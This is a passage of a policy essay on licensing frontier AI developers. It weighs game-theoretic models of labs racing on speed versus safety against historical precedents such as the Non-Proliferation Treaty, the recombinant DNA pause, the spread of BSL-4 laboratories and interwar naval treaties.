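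The formula comes from the trade-off a lab faces when it slows down by one month on its own. It loses r because its payoff comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its rivals become more likely to win. In return, it gets only one Nth of the safety gain that the industry would get if every lab slowed down, because the other labs' research remains just as dangerous. The lab accepts the delay if that one Nth is worth at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle for the full safety gain, Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

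Gan's baseline has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth three times B, so π is one half. The discounting term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% and the contest term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, so a racing lab's hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the labs arrive together, their odds of winning don't change, and the industry gets the full safety benefit of each month. The industry's hurdle is therefore r, or 0.25%. Racing labs demand 33 times as much safety for a month of delay as they would if they chose a pace together.

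| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
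| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed half as important to the prize (κ halved) | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, speed twice as important to the prize (κ doubled) | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The prize and the labs' failure to count all the danger their own research adds make each other worse, so there is no single correct way to divide the reduction in risk between them. Removing the prize first, as in the first three rows, lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or 91% of the total reduction. If Gan instead starts by making each lab count all the danger its research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize after that accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the reduction, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

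Requiring labs to do more safety research reduces risk less than one might hope, because labs also speed up. When every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25% in Gan's model, the labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%. Risk still falls from 75% to 53.6%, but combining the same safety share with a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4.1%. For the same reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord of September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to safety audits but no speed limit, to slow the race. If the audits made safety research more productive, labs would cancel out roughly 26 to 34% of the gain by going faster.

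In theory, publishing everything works much better. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so the lab would bear all the danger it added. The labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule, without being forced to. Gan warns that real publication is late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read it too. Plan A attempts something similar by requiring open research.

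### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies all come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". Gan then assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on research and picks the κ that makes them do so. His model therefore takes the speed of the race as given rather than predicting it. He uses the model to work out how strong the contest must be to explain that speed, then calculates what would happen if something changed. The calculated changes are more informative than the assumed starting point.

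The method fails for some starting points. No value of κ makes labs choose 50% if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same is true if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because impatience and the shared hazard would then push labs past 50% even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, though the surveys don't assume a race at full speed.

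The labs in his model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, but a licensed company selling a profitable product might not mind waiting.

### Applying the model to licences

Gan does not model licences, so applying his results to them is an inference. Applied this way, they conflict with Tullock's, because Tullock's contest disappears if everyone who qualifies gets a licence, while in Gan's model every extra lab makes the others race harder. Going from three licensees to four would raise the risk from 75% to 81%, and going from three to two would lower it to 53%. With one licensee (N = 1), the contest term is zero and the hurdle is r, the same as under a common rule, so by this measure a single consortium would be as cautious as an industry that had agreed on a pace.

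But Gan's race starts after someone has decided which labs take part. The competition to be chosen happens earlier, and it should be fiercest when there is only one, very valuable licence. Issuing fewer licences therefore slows the race among licensed labs but intensifies the competition to become one. Neither model is enough to determine which is worse, because each leaves out one of the two contests.

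Gan's result about the number of labs also depends on his assumption that, at a given research share, the industry's total danger stays the same however many labs there are, so each of four labs contributes a quarter of it. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the contest part of the hurdle is highest with three labs, at 7.5% a month, and falls to about 7.2% with four. Individual labs could then slow down a little as others joined. Total risk would still rise in every case he calculated, up to five labs, because more labs would be doing dangerous research.

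How the authority awards licences would affect κ and the size of the prize. If the first lab to reach each new level gets the licence for the next one, speed matters more. Doubling κ is enough to make labs put everything except the compulsory 5% for safety into research. If licences depend instead on security and testing, a lead is worth less. Halving κ lengthens the takeoff period to 29 months and lowers the risk to 49%.

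A licence could even slow its holder down, because profits that a licensee keeps whether or not it is ahead give it something to lose. Those profits belong in B, not in Π, so they are not the reason to race that the prize argument takes them to be. If licensing doubled B and left the prize unchanged, π would fall from one half to one third, and the hurdle would fall from 8.3% to about 5.8% a month. The labs' speed would then be between the two-lab and three-lab rows of the table. This would work only if licensees believed they would keep their licences even if a rival pulled ahead.

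The threat of losing a licence might reduce the danger that labs impose on each other. In Gan's model, the risk falls to 33% when each lab takes into account all the danger it creates. A regulator could try to approximate this by charging licensees in proportion to the danger they create, or by revoking the licences of the most dangerous. Either approach would require measuring the danger first. The AI Futures Project suggests having several outside assessors, with access like that of employees, estimate each company's risk, and capping that risk at perhaps 1% a month. It expects companies to put pressure on the assessors.

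A speed limit on all licensees does more than any of these. The best limit in Gan's model would cut the share of computing power that labs spend on research from 50% to 0.06%. He assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power spent on it, so labs would begin at about a thirtieth of their racing speed. They would speed up as they acquired more chips, but the first few years would look more like Plan S than supervised scaling. The calculation finds the limit that is best for the labs' own profits and ignores everyone else's losses from a catastrophe.

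Looser limits still help. If every lab spent 10% on capability research, the risk would be 52%, and at 5% it would be 40%. The AI Futures Project proposes something close to the 5% limit. At least 70% of computing power would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research that companies have to publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The proposal also combines more safety research with a limit on speed, which avoids the problem of labs racing faster because they are safer.

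The limit needs enforcing, however. It keeps the labs level, but any one of them could still improve its odds by secretly going faster.

### Fewer competitors, or less to lose

Having few competitors is also better in other models, though not always for Gan's reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts with a fixed pool of resources that firms divide among themselves, whereas each lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power when it joins. Each firm splits its portion of the pool between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its portion into speed, so the industry gets faster and less safe without using any more resources.

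Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect AGI to be bad for them on average and race anyway. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In a crowded industry, then, a regulator could infer very little from a company's licence application about whether the company thought the technology worth building.

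The critical number also affects whether regulators should ration chips. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but with few firms they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is quite close to licensing a few companies and keeping them well supplied, and very unlike schemes that also keep the licensees short of chips.

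Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of the trade-off between safety and speed in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each firm can give up some safety to raise its score, the highest score wins, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster happens. A disaster is equally bad for everyone. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how bad it is for a firm if a rival wins without a disaster, from 0 (the firm doesn't mind) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

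A small example shows why this matters for licences. Suppose two equal firms each have an 80% chance of avoiding disaster and a 50% chance of winning. One of them could lower that first chance to 70% and win for certain. Suppose also that a safe win is worth 1 to this firm, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe win 1 − e, where e is enmity. If the firm stays careful, its expected value is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5(1 − e)), or 0.8 − 0.4e. If it lowers its safety, its expected value is 0.7, which is better for the firm whenever e is above 0.25.

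A licensing scheme can raise or lower enmity (e). If the winner gets an exclusive licence and the loser has to close its frontier programme, e will be high. If the loser can still get a licence later, or a share of the profits, e will be lower and the firm may decide not to take the risk. Gan's model leads to the same conclusion, since a guaranteed place in the top tier raises B. The incentive to race depends on how much better off the winner is than the loser, so neither result implies that valuable licences always make companies race.

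### Slowing down without being forced

The models disagree more about whether a company that slows down can expect its rivals to follow. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that rivals should follow if the company can commit convincingly to slowing down, and that everyone may end up better off. Gan finds that a small slowdown makes rivals slow down only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where Π is the prize and N is the number of labs. With two labs, this is always true. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3B. In Gan's baseline it is worth exactly 3B, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. With four, the prize would have to be worth more than 8B, and below that rivals would speed up.

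He also considers a large reduction, in which one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06% and the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, but this drop is only 27% of the one a common rule would bring. An authority that licensed one careful developer and hoped the others would imitate it would probably be disappointed.

The labs in Gan's model choose a research share and stick to it, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up or reward one that slows down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily at speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but if either goes above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits.

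Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and they can pace themselves along the threshold. Between these values, either outcome is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

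A licensing authority would have a different job in each case. At a low hazard, both firms would rather race than pace themselves, so both would oppose a speed limit. The authority would have to impose one, and would do so because of the harm to everyone else, which the firms ignore. In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither wants to be the only one doing it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396, only 1.5% less, by slowing down for a while against a rival that never does. Here the authority may only need to assure each firm that the other will slow down, which is much easier than forcing them. Katzke and Futerman think that states are in this position.

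Fiercer competition can make pacing easier to sustain in this model. If the hazard is the same however far the firms go past the threshold, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first boundary from 0.5 to 0.25, so pacing becomes possible at hazards where the firms would previously have raced. This happens because racing together earns rivals less when they take more from each other. Gan gets the opposite result from a larger prize. Much of the difference may be because the labs in his model can't see a rival speeding up and respond.

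Whether firms keep to a slower pace can depend on how soon they see a rival's progress. AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, and Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of a rival's progress only when it deploys a model. With g at 0.5 and a delay of six months, a firm that cheats can build up a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing fails if the delay is too long, unless the hazard can rise high enough to deter the firms by itself. A licence that required inspectors inside the company would shorten the delay, and might make licensees want to keep to a speed limit.

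The same two economists are less encouraging about transparency in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where firms can stop but never restart. Each firm would like to stop only after seeing its rival stop, but is unsure whether its rival ever would. If trust is low, they race until disaster comes. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because firms lose less by waiting to see what their rival does. Early stopping works again only when monitoring becomes very fast. So if a regulator published slightly better information about licensees, firms might wait more without being any more likely to stop. A rule that made all firms stop on the same day would avoid the problem.

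*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that danger never deters competitors, however large the potential catastrophe, because the loss appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out when they decide when to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger does stop firms from racing. The disagreement seems to be about what happens if one competitor holds back. If a rival deploys anyway, the loss is the same and there is no reason to wait, but if the rival would also hold back, waiting prevents the loss. An enforceable limit on all licensees would move them from the first situation to the second, but a safety warning from the regulator would not.

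Evolutionary models drop the assumption that companies calculate all this. Instead, strategies that do well spread through a population. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a race studied by Han and colleagues, in which teams either take safety precautions or ignore them over W rounds of development. Teams divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speed in each round, and compete for a prize B at the end. Two safe teams finish together and split the prize, so each gets an average of B/(2W) per round from it.

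Suppose, using invented numbers, that ignoring precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast but gives it some chance of losing everything, and that the precautions themselves cost nothing. Against a safe rival, a reckless team gets 60% of the market income in each round, where a safe team would get 50%. It also triples its prize money per round, because it wins the whole prize instead of half and does so in two thirds of the time. If nearly all the money is in the prize, recklessness is more profitable on average as long as the chance of losing everything is below two thirds, but if nearly all of it is in the market, that chance must be below one sixth. Licensees that could sell products under a shared ceiling for many years would be closer to the second case, so they would have much less reason to skip precautions than companies whose profits all depended on finishing first.

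## What happened when rules recognised a permitted top tier

Two older cases give some evidence of how governments behave when only some of them are allowed a dangerous technology. Economic models can't show this, though they can show how a licence might change a company's incentives. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to have them. In biology, tiered safety rules let laboratories handle the deadliest pathogens if they have the right equipment and procedures. The treaty permanently closed its top tier to newcomers, whereas almost any government with enough money can build a top-tier laboratory.

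### Two classes of nuclear state

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature in July 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA). Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so.

Every other member promises not to build or receive nuclear weapons, and accepts inspections of all its peaceful nuclear activities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty doesn't require the five recognised states to accept the same inspections. In return, all members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to help others develop it are supposed to do so. All members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming,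 but the treaty sets no deadline for either. Any recognised state that has joined can block an amendment. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear-weapon states, which is quite close to giving five companies permanent licences with no limit on what they may build. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s, and limits on launchers and tests came from separate agreements. The superpowers had been racing for years before the treaty, so this growth isn't evidence that recognition made them race harder. It does suggest that permission without a limit won't slow down those who have it.

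The cutoff date removed one incentive in the prize argument. It had passed before anyone could sign, so no state could become the sixth recognised power by hurrying. An AI agreement could copy this by licensing only companies that had trained a frontier model before negotiations began. Other companies would then have no reason to build capacity in order to qualify, but the licensed companies would be permanently protected from newcomers.

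### India's objection

The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). India abstained and has never joined. Its diplomats complained that the treaty made everyone else give up nuclear weapons while the five recognised nuclear powers gave up nothing, except perhaps at some unspecified future time. They wanted the same agreement to stop the five from making more weapons.

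On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the desert in Rajasthan and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

The word "peaceful" sounded less strange then, because engineers in the 1960s had hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The treaty provides for sharing any benefits of such explosions with members that have no nuclear weapons, at a price that excludes research costs. But it also forbids those members to build any nuclear explosive, because a device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city. India had not joined, so the ban didn't apply to it. An AI agreement that allowed a training run for civilian purposes but banned the same run for military ones would invite a similar dispute.

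India's nuclear project fits the prize argument less well than it first appears to, because it started before the treaty's two classes existed. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in October 1964. Later that year, India's prime minister approved preparatory work on a nuclear explosive, more than three years before anyone could sign the treaty. India regarded the two classes as discrimination, stayed outside the treaty and built the device. The classes gave India a reason not to join and a good public argument, but they can't have caused the project.

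India's treatment since then could still encourage other states to try. After the 1974 explosion, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten control over what they sold. India tested weapons openly in 1998, yet in 2008 the group exempted it from a rule against nuclear trade with states that don't accept full inspections. India thus got many of the benefits of belonging to the top class without the legal status. If an AI agreement refused to license latecomers, they might reasonably doubt that the refusal would last once one of them became an important market or ally.

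### Prestige, security and technical capacity

At least three things may have led India to build the bomb: it wanted equal status with the recognised powers, it feared China, and it had reactors and trained scientists. The prize argument relies mainly on the desire for status, since licensing only some states creates a difference in status. If security or technical capacity explains most nuclear programmes, the treaty's division of states into two classes matters less.

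The other states that built nuclear weapons outside the recognised five are Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel has never acknowledged its weapons, and South Africa revealed its own only in 1993, after dismantling them. A state that mainly wanted prestige would have little reason to keep its bomb secret. Pakistan started its weapons programme soon after losing a war to India in 1971. North Korea joined the treaty and later announced its withdrawal. The treaty allows a state to withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that its "supreme interests" are in danger. Prestige may have contributed to some of these decisions, but all four governments also had enemies they feared.

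The current debate among American allies also concerns security. Dalton (2026) examines the idea that the United States should accept nuclear weapons in friendly countries, at a time when its relations with allies are becoming more transactional. He calls the belief that the bomb would solve a country's security problems "wishful thinking". The allies considering it have lived with the treaty's two classes for decades, but their confidence in American protection has changed.

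A state that fears a rival's licensed AI would want its own even if licences carried no prestige. This gives some support to critics of licensing, but for a different reason from the one in the prize argument. The fear depends on the capability the licence permits, so a low shared ceiling on capability might help almost as much as a ban.

Most excluded states accepted the treaty, but that doesn't show they thought it was fair. H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum in which historians review recent scholarship, finds that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop proliferation for less than noble reasons. It says the story "was not so simple" as the popular account, in which the excluded states gave up weapons in exchange for civil technology and a promise of disarmament. Pressure from the two superpowers probably produced some of the restraint. The survival of an AI agreement might likewise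 depend more on whether Washington and Beijing both want it than on whether other states consider it fair.

### Did peaceful nuclear help spread weapons?

Civil technology is the treaty's main offer to the excluded states, but according to *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009), accepting it makes a bomb easier to build. The paper's statistical analysis covered more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that peaceful nuclear help, even training scientists or supplying research reactors, made countries more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" help does not exist.

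The suppliers don't seem to have chosen the safest customers. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), also by Fuhrmann, uses the same kind of data and finds very little evidence that concern about proliferation determined who received help.

*Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a critical reply to Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation*. Matthew Kroenig had a narrower explanation of proliferation than Fuhrmann, linking it to sensitive help, such as technology for making weapons material. The difference matters for AI because Kroenig's explanation would let a supplier safely share a lot of civil technology as long as it kept back a few dangerous items, but if Fuhrmann is right, ordinary help is risky too.

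*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) compares countries that were running or building nuclear power reactors with countries that were doing neither. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth, sets out three ways a power programme might lead to a bomb. It could provide the means, since power reactors produce plutonium and employ people with relevant skills. It could provide a motive, because nuclear officials might push for a weapons programme that would bring them money and prestige. Or it could provide cover, because a country can claim it wants a sensitive facility only to make reactor fuel.

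In Miller's view, the same programme also makes cheating harder. A country building reactors buys materials from foreign companies, which gives intelligence agencies more chances to learn what it is doing. Its reactors, research centres and scientists are easy to identify, and many of its facilities are inspected. The country also becomes more vulnerable to sanctions, because foreign suppliers can cut off a civil programme it has invested heavily in.

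He found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, those with power reactors were not significantly more likely to acquire a bomb. His evidence for the two restraining mechanisms is preliminary.

When an event is rare, a real difference can still be reported as "not significantly more likely". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 of 30 countries with reactors start weapons programmes, compared with 5 of 100 countries without them. The rate is twice as high with reactors. But if all eight programmes were distributed at random among the 130 countries, at least three would fall in the reactor group about 27% of the time, so the difference wouldn't be statistically significant. Few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, so any study of the question has this problem.

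Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because they measured different things. Many countries sign agreements or receive research reactors without building a power station. The plutonium in India's 1974 device came from a research reactor, not a power station. The direction of causation in Fuhrmann's study is also uncertain, since a government that secretly wanted a bomb would have good reason to seek civilian nuclear help.

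Other studies in Miller's survey mostly agree that technical capacity matters. They link weapons programmes to IAEA help with producing and processing nuclear fuel, and to domestic resources such as uranium deposits and chemical engineers. Some researchers also warn that competition among suppliers leads to a "race to the bottom" in export standards. Countries that issue AI licences or sell AI chips could similarly offer easier conditions to win business from one another.

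The dispute is a reason for some caution about Belfield's suggestion that an AI agreement offer chips to countries that comply. Importing chips makes a country more capable of breaking the agreement, but also gives the supplier something to withhold. Controlling the supply should be easier than it was for nuclear technology, since Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each kind of sensitive nuclear item, while many of the steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. Controlling how the chips are used may be harder, because the same chips can carry out permitted and forbidden training, whereas a country with a power reactor still needs to separate the plutonium and build a weapon, which inspectors can look for.

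The treaty's members may have avoided nuclear weapons because of it, or they may have joined because they didn't want nuclear weapons anyway. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these explanations in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how inclined each country was to make such commitments from its willingness to join other treaties, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Membership was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons.

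That result is some evidence against the strongest version of the prize argument, which holds that recognising a top class makes everybody else want to join it. But it reflects the whole treaty, including its inspections and the pressure behind it. It also can't show whether a treaty that recognised no nuclear states would have worked better, because several states had nuclear weapons throughout the period. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so an AI agreement could start with nobody in the top class, which was not possible for nuclear diplomats in 1968.

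### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1974, biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, known as recombinant DNA work. That July, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The group worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

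Scientists generally observed the pause, although no law required it. It lasted until February 1975, when Berg and his colleagues held a conference at Asilomar in California. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this principle into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. The guidelines still prohibited some experiments.

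The people who wrote these rules could draw on earlier work. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1965 scheme that ranked pathogens by danger and laboratories by containment, and a 1969 proposal for four levels of risk. By 1976, scientists also had decades of experience of how infections happened in laboratories. A 1949 survey of about 5,000 laboratories had found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. An AI regulator would have no comparable record for superintelligence and, if Scher and colleagues are right, no tests that could establish its safety.

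The new rules soon affected a commercial race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978, the American guidelines required the highest level of containment for copying the human insulin gene, so a Harvard team took its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. Genentech and its partners avoided the strictest requirements by building the gene from chemicals instead, and they were the first to succeed.

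Both responses could count as displacement, but neither was obviously dangerous. The Harvard team moved its work to a laboratory with the required containment, and Genentech's method avoided handling the natural human gene. The rules changed how the teams competed but did not stop the race. Displacement in AI might be more harmful if developers stayed below a compute threshold and built better algorithms instead.

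NIH relaxed the guidelines considerably over the following years. This was reasonable, because experience had given little support to the original fears. Scientists had also asked for looser rules, so critics of licensing might see the change as a case of licensees successfully pressing for it. Such rules can also expand again. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards while reducing the paperwork for low-risk research.

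The pause is the closest either case comes to a period with no permitted top tier, but it is only weak evidence about a long ban on frontier AI. It lasted about seven months, relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Everyone also expected the work to resume. Researchers had little to lose by waiting, while an AI company with large data centres would be losing money every month.

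### The growth of maximum-containment laboratories

Laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola and Lassa viruses, now operate at biosafety level 4, or BSL-4. In most of them, researchers wear sealed suits with their own air supply. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries, of which 51 were working, three were under construction and 15 were planned. The total in 2021 was 59 in 23 countries.

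The Japan Times (2023) reports that there were only 25 such laboratories about a decade earlier. The number would then have almost tripled, but the later count includes laboratories that weren't yet working. If the earlier count left those out, the fair comparison is with the 51 that were working, which is about double.

No complete international register of BSL-4 laboratories exists, and counts differ a lot. Garbuglia and colleagues cite one study that found 110 in 34 countries and a World Health Organization figure of only 43. Counts conflict even for one country. King's College London credited India with two BSL-4 laboratories in 2023, but when ministers laid the foundation stone for another in January 2026, Lokmat Times' *HM Shah lays foundation stone for India's first state-run BSL-4 lab* (2026) called it the country's second. If governments and researchers can't agree on the number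 of large, specialised buildings, a register of licensed AI projects would need a precise definition and compulsory reporting from the start.

King's College London links the growth to the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, the SARS outbreak of 2003 and, later, COVID-19. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, nine countries announced plans for 12 new laboratories, and five of those countries would be building their first. Morse (2025), in *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, also lists MERS, Ebola, Zika, bird flu and monkeypox as outbreaks that encouraged building.

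Most of these laboratories don't appear to be military projects. Of the 66 whose owners King's College London could identify, 41 belonged to government public health bodies, 13 were primarily defence laboratories, ten belonged to universities and two were private.

Governments and directors do mention prestige and money as well as disease. At the Indian ceremony, Home Minister Amit Shah said the laboratory would speed up vaccine development, reduce reliance on foreign testing and help India become a global leader in biotechnology. In Canada, the University of Saskatchewan expects to open the country's second top-level site in 2027. According to Global News' *Saskatoon’s VIDO expecting high containment lab certification next year* (2026), the site's director talked about responding to the next pathogen and training staff, and he expects the site to attract talent and investment from around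 the world.

People opening an expensive public building are likely to emphasise health, so these statements don't settle what motivated the decisions. The timing is better evidence. The top tier had already existed for decades when building accelerated, which suggests that outbreaks mattered more than the tier's existence.

More entrants don't necessarily mean more racing. Canada's BSL-4 laboratory doesn't lose much of its value when India opens one, and both countries may benefit from each other's research. In the models of AI racing, by contrast, a company worries that a rival's success will leave it with much less. The growth in BSL-4 laboratories therefore supports the claim that an open top tier attracts entrants, but it is weak evidence about whether licensed AI companies would hurry.

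The history of BSL-4 laboratories also can't show what a prohibition would have done. Ebola would still infect people if every one of these laboratories closed, and doctors would still need someone to study it. Much of the demand for the laboratories comes from natural pathogens, whereas there will be no superintelligence to study or defend against unless somebody builds it.

There is more reason to worry about how carefully laboratories are run. According to King's College London, most of the planned laboratories will be in countries with relatively low scores for governance and stability, and oversight has not so far strengthened alongside the building boom. Only one of the 27 countries has comprehensive national legislation on research that others could misuse to cause harm. The international standard for managing these risks, ISO 35001, is voluntary in most places. Open entry spread laboratories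 more effectively than supervision, and AI licences could have the same problem if each country set and enforced its own conditions.

Some of the most controversial research takes place one level below BSL-4. King's College London found 57 laboratories that describe themselves as "BSL-3+", meaning they add precautions to BSL-3 without meeting the requirements of BSL-4. Scientists have used such laboratories to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus and to make dangerous pathogens more transmissible. No international guidance defines BSL-3+, and states don't have to declare these laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention's reporting system, as they do BSL-4 laboratories. Researchers aren't necessarily avoiding BSL-4 on purpose, since the required level depends partly on how dangerous the original pathogen is and whether treatments exist. But an influenza virus made more transmissible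 could spread much further than Ebola, and the rules for handling it are less clear.

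## What happened when treaties set ceilings or bans

Influenza research one level below BSL-4 isn't clear evidence of displacement, because no rule had pushed it there. Arms treaties are a better test because they limited some weapons or weapons tests, left similar ones lawful, and applied to governments that went on competing. If the displacement argument is right, competition should have moved into whatever each treaty still allowed. How much that mattered depends on how much competition moved and whether the replacement was as dangerous.

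### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships that their treasuries did not want to pay for. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It set a long-term cap on each country's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but less protected battlecruisers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991), the caps followed a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan and 1.75 each for France and Italy. The treaty also limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons each and, with a few exceptions, banned building any for ten years.

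The rules were looser for cruisers, the smaller, faster warships that protected or attacked merchant shipping. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could have. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) explains why. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, argued that Britain's need for smaller warships depended on its empire and trade routes, whatever other navies had. France made a similar argument. Most navies also had plenty of small warships left over from the war, so nobody was competing to build them, and negotiators saw no reason to endanger the battleship deal over them.

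Designers then developed the most powerful ship that would not count as a capital ship, the heavy cruiser, with 8-inch guns and a weight close to 10,000 tons. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) calls it "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although the war had given European navies no reason to want one. Navies wanted heavy cruisers because they were the biggest ships allowed in their class and because other navies had them. The article predicted that navies would spend still more on faster destroyers, better-armed aircraft carriers and perhaps new battlecruisers to counter them.

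By February 1937, the British Commonwealth had 15 cruisers with 8-inch guns built or under construction, the United States 18, Japan 12, France and Italy 7 each, and Germany 3, according to Hansard (1937). At 10,000 tons each, those 62 ships would have weighed 620,000 tons. The United States alone gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships under the Washington treaty, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). Some of those capital ships were old and would have been scrapped anyway, but navies would also have built some cruisers without the treaty. Competition in large warships therefore seems to have shrunk as well as shifted to cruisers.

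The cruiser race also moved quite slowly. *Treaty Cruiser* dates it from 1922, when Japan announced a large building programme. In 1925, though, the Nelson Evening Mail's *British Cruiser Programme* reported Japanese figures showing 21 Japanese cruisers and destroyers under construction, six British cruisers and no American ships of either type. An article from about 1927 in the newspaper archive Papers Past used each navy's totals to argue that there was no race. Hall puts Britain and the United States on the brink of a race in 1929, seven years after the treaty.

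The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap for Britain, the United States and Japan by limiting their fleets of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain dropped three planned heavy cruisers, according to a statement by its navy minister in Papers Past. The United States had planned 23 and agreed to complete no more than 15 before 1936, with an option on three more. Japan would stay at 12. France and Italy did not accept the new limits, so Britain still had to worry about their growing fleets. Japan reportedly built some cruisers about 3,000 tons over the limit while declaring them legal.

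The London treaty counted cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches separately, so competition shifted again, with Japan and later the United States building large cruisers with fifteen smaller guns. *Treaty Cruisers* suggests that such a ship might beat a heavy cruiser at close range, because 6-inch guns could fire two to three times as many shots per minute.

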